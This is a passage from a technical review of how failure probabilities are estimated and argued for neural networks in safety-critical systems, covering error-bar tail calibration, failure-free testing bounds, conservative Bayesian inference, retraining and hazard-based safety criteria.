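Smaller errors in σ are harder to catch. If the true σ were 0.11, about 7 targets in 100 would lie outside, which could easily be chance, yet the undetected rate would be 2.4 times the calculated one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network with this kind of error. The network locates the corners of a runway and attaches an uncertainty to each position. Its uncertainties were well calibrated on ordinary images, but slightly overconfident. Slight overconfidence would be harmless for many purposes, but a calculation based on the far tail magnifies its effect.

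The landing system also has a monitor that needs no true values while it runs. It borrows from satellite navigation the idea of checking whether measurements are consistent with one another. This check provides some evidence beyond the network's stated uncertainty, whereas Paven's calculation has no such evidence. The paper still calls for comprehensive validation of both the uncertainties and the monitor across varied operating conditions.

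### Why the tails matter more than the average fit

The check on error bars tests the model at two standard deviations, but the failure probability in the worked example depends on errors of three or more. The model can fit badly that far out even if it fits well at two.

Suppose σ really is 0.1 for 99% of inputs, spread evenly over the three groups, but the noise is five times as wide for the remaining 1%, perhaps because of an intermittent fault. The error bars would still contain 94.8% of targets, so they would pass the check. But the undetected rate would be about 1.4 × 10⁻³, which is 13 times the calculated figure and in the SIL 2 band.

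The occasional wide noise would also change which inputs cause most of the undetected failures. Inputs with a prediction of 1.0 contribute almost nothing in the original calculation, because the boundary is six standard deviations away, but with the wide noise they contribute about three-quarters of the undetected failures. Wider error bars would be a poor remedy. Bars of 3.72 standard deviations would flag every input with a prediction of 1.3, and the undetected rate calculated under the Gaussian assumption would drop below one in a billion. However, the true rate would still be about 1.0 × 10⁻³, and false alarms would rise from 1.7% of all inputs to nearly 10%.

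Noise can also be lopsided. Paven's example is Poisson noise, for which symmetric error bars are wrong. The calculation understates the risk if the longer tail points toward the failure region and may overstate it if the tail points away.

Fischer devotes part of his thesis to testing the noise model. He prefers to check the residuals, the differences between predictions and targets, with a normal quantile plot, which compares them with the values expected from a Gaussian. If the noise is Gaussian, the points fall on a straight line. In his demonstration, a network learned a sine wave with Gaussian noise from 100 examples. A histogram of the residuals did not look very Gaussian, but the points in the quantile plot followed the line. When he tested a network on inputs beyond its training range, the plot bent away from the line at the upper end.

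He also recommends the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. This test is weak in the tails. For the noise with occasional wide values, the gap is only about 0.003, which would reach the usual 5% threshold only with over 170,000 residuals. A quantile plot would do much better. Among 1,000 residuals, about four would lie more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with only one in 16,000 for a Gaussian. But a sample of 100 residuals would probably contain no such values, and a developer who had removed outliers from the data would have removed them as well.

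Weather forecasters face a similar difficulty with extreme events. They usually compare forecasts using proper scoring rules, such as cross-entropy, which on average reward a forecaster for stating the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that no such rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and shows that using several rules together does not solve the problem. It also finds that a forecast can be calibrated in the ordinary sense without being calibrated in its tail.

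Their alternative compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would, and separately compares the sizes of the excesses. For a network with a fixed failure boundary, the frequency comparison is the relevant one, since any value past the boundary counts as a failure. But it requires observed cases beyond a high threshold, and a safety-critical system should have very few.

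Developers could instead try to train a network to be calibrated in the tails. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that giving extreme outcomes more weight in the error measure does not guarantee this, and suggests adding a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. That seems more promising, although the penalty still has to be estimated from whatever extreme cases the training data contain.

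### Decisions in classification

For a classification network, the corresponding calculation uses the class probabilities. Neither thesis gives it explicitly, but it follows from the same reasoning. The assessor adds up the probability of the dangerous class over the inputs that the system accepts as safe, then divides by the total number of inputs. The result depends on the rule that turns probabilities into decisions.

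Fischer bases this rule on a loss matrix, which lists the cost of each decision for each true class. In medicine he would have experienced staff set the costs by hand. The expected loss of deciding on class j is

Rⱼ(x) = Σₖ Lₖⱼ P(k|x)

where Lₖⱼ is the cost of choosing class j when the true class is k. The system chooses the class with the lowest expected loss.

In the earlier screening example, an output of 0.9 for "tumour" became about 0.08 after correction for the real class proportions. With illustrative losses of 100 for a missed tumour and 1 for a false alarm, the expected loss is 8.3 for deciding "normal" and 0.92 for deciding "tumour". The system should therefore choose "tumour", even though the image is probably normal. Under these losses, it should choose "tumour" whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds about 1%.

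The correction for class proportions has to come first, and Fischer describes it wrongly. He defines the prior probabilities as the real proportions, 1% and 99%, and tells the reader to divide the outputs by them. For a network trained on equal numbers of each class, that turns an output of 0.9 for the rarer class into 0.999 instead of 0.08. This may be a slip in the writing, but an assessor who followed the text would make the probabilities much less accurate.

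Fischer also describes a rejection threshold θ, which a human expert chooses. If the largest class probability is below θ, the system makes no decision and passes the case to a person. Paven recommends a similar option but notes that it may be impossible in a system that has to respond in real time.

A rejection threshold can conflict with a loss matrix. With θ at 0.95, an image with a 4% chance of a tumour would pass the threshold, because "normal" has a probability of 0.96. A system that then chose the most probable class would decide "normal", although "tumour" has the lower expected loss under the matrix above. A designer can avoid this by treating referral as a third decision with its own loss. If that loss is 0.5, the system should refer any image with a tumour probability between 0.5% and 50%, and accept an image as normal only below 0.5%.

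Under that rule, missed tumours cannot exceed 0.5% of all images, provided the probabilities are accurate. A limit of 10⁻⁴ would require a network that reliably distinguishes a probability of 0.9999 from one of 0.999. Few developers have enough data to check this, which is the tail problem again.

Designers still use rejection, but they don't always base it on the network's own probabilities. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a family of monitors that estimate uncertainty separately, for instance with an ensemble of models, and discard outputs judged too uncertain.

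### Fischer's claims for the method

Fischer concludes that the calculated probability takes into account "all the hazard sources of the problem". By hazard sources he mainly means three causes of inaccurate predictions: an unfamiliar input, sparse training data near it, and poor-quality data near it. He leaves out whether the training data suit the problem. He also sets aside the choice of network because, he says, his earlier chapter explains how to find an optimal one.

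The claim is too strong even for the causes on his list. Fischer acknowledges that no existing method of computing error bars covers every source of error. He answers that developers can deal with missing values, excessive noise and conflicting data beforehand, so that these no longer add uncertainty. But a filled-in value is a guess, and error bars that treat it as a measurement will be too narrow. The mixture model of the input density is also an estimate, and Paven had left open whether anyone could attach error bars to it. A more defensible claim would be that the calculation covers noise of the assumed kind and, with some types of error bar, uncertainty about the weights.

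Fischer also claims that the result is "better founded than the estimates associated with traditional software", but he gives no such estimate for comparison. The claim has some merit, because the calculation's assumptions are explicit and an assessor can change each one to see how much the answer moves, as in the worked example. The traditional estimates may also be a low standard, if Daniels and Tudor are right to reject most failure rates for software. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the calculation depends on error bars, which Nabney and colleagues had found unreliable in Questar.

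Fischer's suggestions for future work are more cautious than his conclusions. He wants guidance on which kind of error bar to use, asks whether a single failure rate is an oversimplification, and proposes trying the calculation on an industrial example. His thesis therefore contains no comparison between a calculated failure rate and one measured by running a real system and counting its failures.

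## Counting failures in tests, and how small a probability they can show

A tester can measure a failure rate without using the network's error bars. The tester treats the finished network as a black box, runs it on many inputs, compares each output with the right answer and counts the failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, call this statistical testing if the test cases are drawn at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. Those probabilities make up the operational profile, which corresponds to p(x) in Paven's calculation. Measured targets replace the model of p(t|x), so the result does not depend on a Gaussian tail.

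In the worked example, Paven's formula gave an undetected failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ when the true rate was 1.85 × 10⁻³. A tester who ran that network on 3,000 random demands would expect five or six undetected failures and have only a 0.4% chance of seeing none. Counting failures would therefore reveal the formula's error, which cannot be found from the calculation alone. But every test needs a correct answer for comparison, and showing that the failure probability is very small takes a very large number of tests.

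### The bound from a failure-free run

Let p be the probability that the network fails on a randomly drawn demand. If the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the tester sees no failures and is willing to accept a risk α of being misled. The tester can then rule out every value of p for which such a clean run would have had a chance below α. The largest value left is

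p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For small p this is very close to ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and ln 20 is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive both forms and show that the approximation always errs on the safe side. (This is Peter Bishop of City, University of London, not the author of *Mixture Density Networks*.)

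The table gives the number of demands needed for three targets. The right-hand column is for a test plan that allows one failure, and its values are calculated by setting the probability of zero or one failure to 5%.

| Failure probability to show | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
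| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,385 |

For a low-demand function, the probability of failure on demand must be below 10⁻³ for SIL 3 and below 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4, the strictest level. Many developers of image classifiers have more than thirty thousand labelled examples, so the counting method can in principle support even SIL 4 for such a function.

A tester who planned 2,995 demands and saw one failure can claim only that the failure probability is below 1.6 × 10⁻³, rather than the 10⁻³ that a test with no failures would have supported. The tester has to decide before starting how many failures the plan allows. Extending the test to 4,742 demands after seeing a failure, and then using the right-hand column, gives the network a second chance to pass. A network with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

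Networks that meet the requirement will often fail the test too. If the true probability of failure per demand is 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the permitted value, the network has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands. Even at 10⁻⁴, the chance is 26%. Developers who want to pass the first time therefore need a network much better than the requirement.

### What the bound assumes

Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions in IEC 61508 for a function with a low demand rate. The test demands must follow the same distribution as real ones, the runs must be independent with respect to the cause of failure, and the tester must be able to detect any failure. The function must also undergo more than 100 tests with no failures. Failures are relatively easy to detect in a nuclear protection system, because the system should shut down the reactor in every simulated emergency.

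Failures are harder to count for neural networks, because someone has to supply the true target for each input. If the people checking the outputs miss 10% of failures at random, the true bound is only about 11% higher than the calculated one. Mistakes shared by the training and test data are worse. If the same people labelled both and consistently mislabelled one kind of image, the network may learn the mistake. The test will then count it as a success every time, so running more tests would not help.

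The best-known use of the method was on the computer-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the original requirement was a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁴. Experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the wider safety case then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware system. The software later went through 5,000 simulated demands, which supports 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. (Bishop and colleagues put the minimum at 4,602, which gives slightly less than 99%.) By then, however, the regulators had already licensed the reactor on the strength of qualitative evidence about the software.

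### The ceiling on hourly failure rates

For a system in continuous operation, the tester counts hours instead of demands. If the failure rate is constant, T failure-free hours give an upper limit on that rate of ln(1/α)/T per hour. The table applies this formula to the ceilings of the four integrity levels and to the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
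|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Showing that a network producing one output per second meets the SIL 3 ceiling of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ dangerous errors per output would require about 10¹¹ labelled examples. The real requirement is hard to state because consecutive outputs are not independent.

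Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the figure of 10⁻⁹, which may look absurd. For a critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, they note, it amounts to a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They also quote a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains. They accept such requirements but object to the idea that anyone could show before deployment that complex software meets them.

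Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Reliably telling this system from one ten times worse would require observing three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

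They also considered whether developers could reach the target faster by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 over six versions. If the trend continued, a program that handled one input a minute would need 17 fixes to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Finding the last fault alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed. For the other five programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

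Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in failure data from a command and control system. To reach a mean time to failure of 289 seconds, the developers needed 6,380 seconds of testing, about 22 times that mean. To reach 1,054 seconds, they needed 74,364 seconds, about 70 times the mean. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures show up and get fixed early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

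### What a clean record predicts

A confidence bound is awkward to use in a safety case because it only excludes values of p under which the test result would have been surprising. It does not give the probability that the system will fail next year. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, an observer's beliefs about the failure rate λ, and updates it with the test result.

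Suppose the observer starts with no preference among values of λ and then sees t₀ hours without failure. The chance of this result is exp(−λt₀), so the updated distribution of λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀). The probability of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over this distribution:

R(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to see 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation before giving the system an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours.

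Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore work out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one solution, the observer must start with a 45.8% belief that the system will survive that long. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

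This seems to be the strongest part of their argument, because a short test provides little evidence about rare failures under either Bayesian or classical statistics. Other evidence is needed, most obviously the record of the development method. But if a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the expected chance of failure is still one in twelve. And few developers can show that even one of their earlier products met a target as strict as 10⁻⁹.

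Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure rate because its inputs, and therefore its failures, arrive unpredictably. They accept that software does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect, but reject some engineers' conclusion that it therefore has no failure rate. That conclusion is even harder to defend for neural networks, because nobody expects a trained network to be right on every input, and developers routinely measure its error rate.

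Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about twenty years after their original paper. They found the basic message still valid and the requirements even stricter. The protection system proposed for a new type of British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B's. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but after a billion simulated demands, an assessor would worry less about the sample size than about whether the simulator and the check on the outputs were right.

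They also complained that other authors had misread them as setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can show. They had meant only that each kind of evidence can support claims down to some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can do. In hindsight, they would have put more emphasis on confidence, including doubts about the assumptions themselves.

### Adding prior evidence without overstating it

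A full Bayesian calculation requires a belief about every possible failure probability, which few experts can supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the analyst assumes the worst about everything the expert did not specify.

Bishop and colleagues start with a single belief: the expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure probability is no higher than y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

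y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

Bishop and colleagues examined an informal argument that assessors often make, that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ makes it safe to treat 10⁻³ as certain. With the doubt x at 0.01 and the claimed probability y at 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 0.01, which is ten times worse than 10⁻³ and comes almost entirely from the 1% doubt. To justify 10⁻³ this way, the expert's total doubt would have to be below 0.1%.

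Failure-free tests make the worst possibilities implausible. If the expert is wrong and the network fails on every demand, the first test will reveal it. After n failure-free tests, the most damaging possibility is a failure probability a little above 1/n, high enough to matter but low enough to have gone undetected. The following results show the worst case for several strengths of belief.

| Confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁵ | Worst-case chance of failure before testing | After 3,000 failure-free demands |
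|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, an observer who began by treating all values of p as equally likely would arrive at an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Starting with a 50% belief that the network is very good lowers this estimate by a factor of about three, and a 99% belief lowers it by a factor of about thirty.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a sound way of combining evidence, but the prior belief has to be justified separately, which is difficult. Checking a claim of 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would take 300,000 demands without a failure, and the expert's opinion was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. The calculation also assumes that the tests could have revealed a failure. If there is a 1% chance that the checking software would report success whatever happened, a run without failures does not reduce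 that 1%.

### A version for neural networks

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply this approach to deep networks, meaning networks with many layers. They define the failure probability as the network's generalisation error, weighted by the operational profile:

G = Σ 1[f_N(x) ≠ f(x)] O(x)

Here f_N(x) is the network's classification of input x, f(x) is the true class, O(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. So G is the chance of a wrong answer on a random demand. This counts every misclassification as a failure, although a safety case may concern only a few kinds, such as missing a pedestrian. Confusing a van with a lorry, for example, is usually harmless.

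In this framework, developers first use evidence from building and checking the network to justify an initial belief, such as 90% confidence that G is below 10⁻⁴. They then run the network, count demands without failure, and update the belief conservatively. For the first step, Zhao and colleagues split G into three parts: the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because the classes overlap or the labels are ambiguous; the extra error from choosing a particular architecture; and the extra error from imperfect training. Work on data, design and training should reduce the corresponding parts.

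This helps organise evidence, but networks differ from conventional software. An assessor might reasonably believe that a simple program has no faults, and so that its failure probability is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues hope for something similar in networks, with the two reducible parts of the error at zero, but the error of the best possible classifier would remain. If 1 in 1,000 images is too blurred for anyone to classify, even the best development cannot justify belief in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ unless the system can decline to answer.

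Their one example of turning evidence into a number uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. Imagine a network with a single input, so that all inputs lie on a line. A verification tool proves that the classification stays the same within some distance of each known example. If the true class also stays the same within that distance, and the network classifies the examples correctly, errors can occur only in the gaps between the proven stretches. The failure probability is therefore at most ε, the chance that an input falls in a gap. The expert then chooses a degree of confidence θ to reflect doubts about the tool and the assumptions.

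For illustration, Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely, so ε is the share of the line that lies in the gaps. In practice, an assessor would weight each stretch by the operational profile, so proofs about common inputs would count for more. The larger obstacle is the number of dimensions. If the proven region covers half the range in each dimension, it covers 50% of a line but less than 0.1% of a ten-dimensional space. An image has thousands of dimensions. Unless real images cluster tightly around the examples, ε will be close to 1 and the proof will contribute almost nothing to the prior belief.

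Zhao and colleagues describe the choice of θ as an open challenge, though one that affects all safety cases, and they leave concrete case studies to later work. Their calculation also assumes a frozen network, independent demands and an operational profile that never changes. The framework shows where prior evidence would enter the calculation, but it does not show that anyone can yet obtain evidence strong enough to reduce the testing by much.

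### Using knowledge of the system's structure

Another response to the ceiling is to stop treating the system as a single box. Bishop and Povyakalo ask what a tester can claim when only separate components are available for testing. They first identify every combination of component failures that would bring down the whole system. For each combination they add up the failure-free tests of the components in it, and call the smallest total N_min. The bound for the system is then

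p = ln(1/α)/N_min

This does not require the components to fail independently. It assumes the worst, namely that all failures fall in the least-tested combination.

For example, a system might have three channels and fail if any two of them fail, with 1,000 test demands run on each channel. If the channels run different software, N_min is 2,000, and the bound at 95% confidence is 1.5 × 10⁻³. If they run identical software on the same inputs, they all fail together, so every test on one is a test of all three. N_min is then 3,000 and the bound is 10⁻³. Diverse software therefore supports a weaker claim. It may well be more reliable, but the tester cannot show this without evidence of how far the channels' failures overlap. If the tests are split unevenly across the diverse channels, with 100, 100 and 2,800 demands, the bound rises to 1.5 × 10⁻².

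For a chain that fails if any part fails, such as a network followed by a conventional controller, N_min is the number of tests on the least-tested part. Splitting 3,000 tests evenly between the two parts gives twice the bound of 3,000 tests on the whole chain. The component method is useful when parts are ready at different times, but it never gives a lower bound than testing the complete system with the same total number of tests.

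A tester might also try to save effort through rare-event estimation, which means sampling the inputs most likely to cause failures more often than they occur in practice, and giving their results less weight to compensate. When failures occur, the tester finds more of them and can estimate their rate more precisely, but the method has no benefit when none occur.

To see why, divide the inputs into groups, where group i has a share wᵢ of the operational profile and receives nᵢ tests. If no test fails, then in the worst case all the network's failures are in the group with the highest ratio of wᵢ to nᵢ, and the bound is ln(1/α) times that ratio. The tester minimises the bound by making nᵢ proportional to wᵢ, which sampling from the operational profile already does. The exception is when the tester has independent proof that the network cannot fail on some groups. If the proof covers 90% of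 the operational profile, all the tests can go to the remaining 10%, and the same number of tests gives a bound ten times lower.

Measuring how close each output came to the failure boundary would give more information per test than counting passes and failures. But to estimate a failure probability from near misses, the tester would have to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, and that assumption is the weak point of Paven and Fischer's calculation.

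### Grey-box testing of image classifiers

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, combine testing with an analysis of the internal structure of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Their running example is obstacle detection for freight trains with no driver or other staff on board. They chose trains because the project's original subject, automatic taxiing, take-off and landing of aircraft, did not yet have adequate specifications or data.

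They first analyse the trained network mathematically, layer by layer, and use the result to divide all possible images into classes. They then use these classes to design statistical tests that estimate the remaining probability of a dangerous misclassification, with an upper confidence limit. They call this a grey-box method, and argue that a tester needs to know the network's internal structure to justify claiming that the tests have covered the whole network.

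The division does give some protection against bad luck. A purely random sample of 3,000 images has about a 5% chance of missing a class that makes up one image in 1,000, and a tester who knows the classes can include every one. But by the reasoning above, the division does not lower a failure-free bound unless there is evidence that images in the same class succeed or fail together. That may be hard to show, since the classes reflect how the network processes images rather than what they contain. For example, if the network processes a picture of a person on the track in the same way as a picture of an empty track, both fall in the same class, but the network gets one of them wrong.

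Peleska and colleagues also calculate a hazard rate for the complete detection system and conclude that a camera-only system could stay below 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, the SIL 3 ceiling, on freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They chose this speed limit because they knew of no reliable published failure probabilities for faster trains. The system has three subsystems with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree.

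Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take 30 million failure-free hours. Peleska and colleagues instead calculate the figure by combining much higher failure probabilities for the individual channels in a probabilistic model of the architecture. The model assumes that the channels fail independently, which Butler and Finelli consider impossible to confirm by testing at such low rates. The figure therefore applies to an architecture under stated assumptions, and nobody has measured it on a network.

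### Why retraining restarts the count

Each of these bounds applies only to the set of weights that was tested. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 guidelines, some assessors of conventional software in the nuclear industry treat any modified program as a new one and begin the evaluation again. A correction can introduce a new fault, and the earlier test results put no limit on how often that fault will cause failures.

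The argument is stronger for networks. A programmer who corrects one module can often show that the others are unchanged, and the guidelines accept that a clear modular design makes changes easier to control. Retraining a network, however, may alter every weight. Adding a few hundred images of cyclists at night may improve the network's performance on such images and worsen it on something unrelated. Each new version must therefore handle another 29,956 demands without a failure to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. A developer who retrains every month would have to test about 1,000 labelled demands a day to maintain that claim.

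The demands also have to be new, as with any test set. If a developer adds a failed example to the training data and tries again, the results of a second run on the same demands will be too favourable. Repeated testing can mislead even when the demands are new each time. A network with a true failure probability of 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 demands by luck. If a developer tests ten such networks whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

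Restarting from zero may be too strict if the new network behaves almost exactly like the old one. A developer could argue for keeping the old network's test evidence by running both networks on the same fresh demands. The new network can fail only where the old one also fails or where the two disagree. Its failure probability is therefore at most the old network's plus the probability that it disagrees and is wrong. Testing the second probability takes little labeling, because people need to label only the disagreements.

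Suppose the old network has a bound of 10⁻⁴, and the two networks disagree on 1% of 30,000 new demands. People then label about 300 cases instead of 30,000. If the new network is right in all of them, its bound is 2 × 10⁻⁴, with at least 90% confidence because it combines two 95% claims. The bound grows with every further version unless the developer keeps comparing each one with the original network.

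Zhao and colleagues point to a Bayesian alternative that extends conservative inference to a system that replaces an older one and is probably better. It would let the assessor carry over some confidence from the older system, instead of all or none. They suggest it might eventually support arguments for networks that keep learning in use, which Paven's guidelines excluded.

Either kind of continuity argument requires the old evidence to remain relevant, and often it does not. Nabney and colleagues tell operators to retrain a network when its performance declines, which usually happens because the inputs have changed. The old network's failure-free record then covers demands that the system no longer receives, so the developer cannot carry the count forward to the new network, even if the two networks agree on every input.

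## Arguing safety from analysis of the network

Many safety engineers would rather know that a system cannot fail dangerously than know how rarely it does. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes how this preference divides the people who assess conventional software. Some take a "statistical" position, that an assessor should infer a failure rate from realistic tests or operation. Others take a "perfectionist" position, that the assessor should look for convincing signs that the software has no defects, such as good development practice, inspections and formal proofs.

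Bertolino and Strigini think the perfectionist attitude prevails in industry, although people rarely state it. In their experience, engineers who add a checking step to life-critical software want to raise the chance that it contains no dangerous defects, rather than lower an upper limit on its failure rate.

### When a claim of perfection is stronger

Suppose an assessor believes with probability P₀ that a program is perfect, and that otherwise it fails on each demand with probability θ. The chance that it survives T independent demands is

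P(T) = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − θ)ᵀ

A purely statistical argument sets P₀ to zero, so the chance of survival falls toward zero as T grows, whereas with a perfectionist argument that chance never falls below P₀. The systems and numbers of demands in the table come from Bertolino and Strigini. The other columns are calculated from the formula and the failure-free bound of about 3/n, assuming the aim is a 90% chance that no copy of the system ever fails.

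| System | Demands over its whole life | Highest acceptable failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands that would show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in a nuclear plant, 30 years | 60 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,700 |
| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 85 billion |

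In every row, the required testing is about 28 times the total use. That is feasible for the nuclear plant, but the airliner would need 28 times as many test flights as the whole fleet will ever make. An assessor who is 90% confident that the flight software is perfect can claim the same 90% chance of survival without those test flights.

The 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini consider such confidence plausible only for very simple programs, or for claims about particular kinds of failure that proof or rigorous checks have ruled out. Ideally the assessor would know how often similar proofs had missed a defect, but nobody was collecting those statistics.

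They also warn against dropping the tests. Being 99% confident that a program is perfect doesn't indicate how badly it would behave in the remaining 1% of cases. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and one realistic test can expose a defect like that.

A neural network will almost certainly give some wrong answers, but the narrower claim that it never makes a dangerous error is more promising. For example, a network could miss the best opening for a valve thousands of times and still never close the valve while the pressure is high.

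### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York took the perfectionist position on neural networks. In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, they object that most researchers working on networks for critical uses try to improve performance, and that good performance is not a safety argument. For example, an ensemble of different networks may have low error on a test set, but nobody can determine what function each member performs.

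They make the same complaint about the Aston and Lloyd's Register work, which they cite as an example of validation with error bars. They write that error bars may help with uncertainty in the outputs, but the network remains a black box. An assessor still cannot carry out a hazard analysis, in which engineers go through a system's functions and ask how each could fail and what would happen if it did. Engineers can trace a hazard in conventional software to the code that might cause it, but they cannot trace one to a particular part of a typical network because its behaviour is spread over all its weights.

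This criticism is partly fair. The calculation from error bars shows which inputs contribute most to the failure probability, so it gives some information about how the system fails. But any errors in the network or its noise model carry over into the calculation. If the training data contain no examples of a broken sensor, the calculation will not show what the network does when the sensor breaks, whereas a hazard analysis would at least prompt engineers to consider that case.

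Kurd and Kelly set out their alternative as a hierarchy of goals. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Four criteria support it.

| Criterion | What the network must do | Evidence that Kurd and Kelly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | Map inputs to outputs as the desired function does, or as a safe part of it does | Analysis of individual units and weights |
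| G3 | Behave predictably and repeatably, including while it learns | Limits on learning that come from hazard analysis |
| G4 | Tolerate inputs outside the specified set | Detection and suppression of such inputs, or a guaranteed safe state |
| G5 | Produce no hazardous output, whatever the input | Monitors or limits on the output |

For G2, they reject methods that only vary the inputs and watch the outputs, because these still treat the network as a black box. G3 mainly concerns networks that continue learning in use, which might forget something they previously got right. G4 is optional because the inputs may be reliable enough without it in some applications.

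G5 looks the easiest to satisfy, because a few lines of ordinary code can hold an output within limits, but this helps only with some hazards. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. If a network controls a valve, engineers can often specify a set of safe openings. In Paven's engine example, however, no prediction is hazardous in itself. Output limits cannot distinguish a predicted speed of 1.3 when the true speed is 1.2, which is harmless, from the same prediction when the true speed is 1.7 and the limit is 1.6, which is dangerous. The assessor would have to show that the prediction matches the engine, and Paven's whole argument for statistics was that nobody has an exact description of the engine to compare it with.

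The criteria are also qualitative, so an assessor who accepts the evidence for all four still has to decide how confident to be in it. The 2003 paper leaves the detailed supporting arguments to later work.

*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) makes G2 easier to achieve. The earlier paper required the network to map inputs to outputs "correctly", whereas this one requires it to map them "safely", meaning that developers have removed or controlled the hazards in the mapping. Kurd, Kelly and Austin also object to arguments based on the development process, because a record of good team management and coding practice does not explain how the network's behaviour became safer. Much of the evidence required by the Aston guidelines is about process, although the guidelines also require tests of the finished network.

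### A network built from rules

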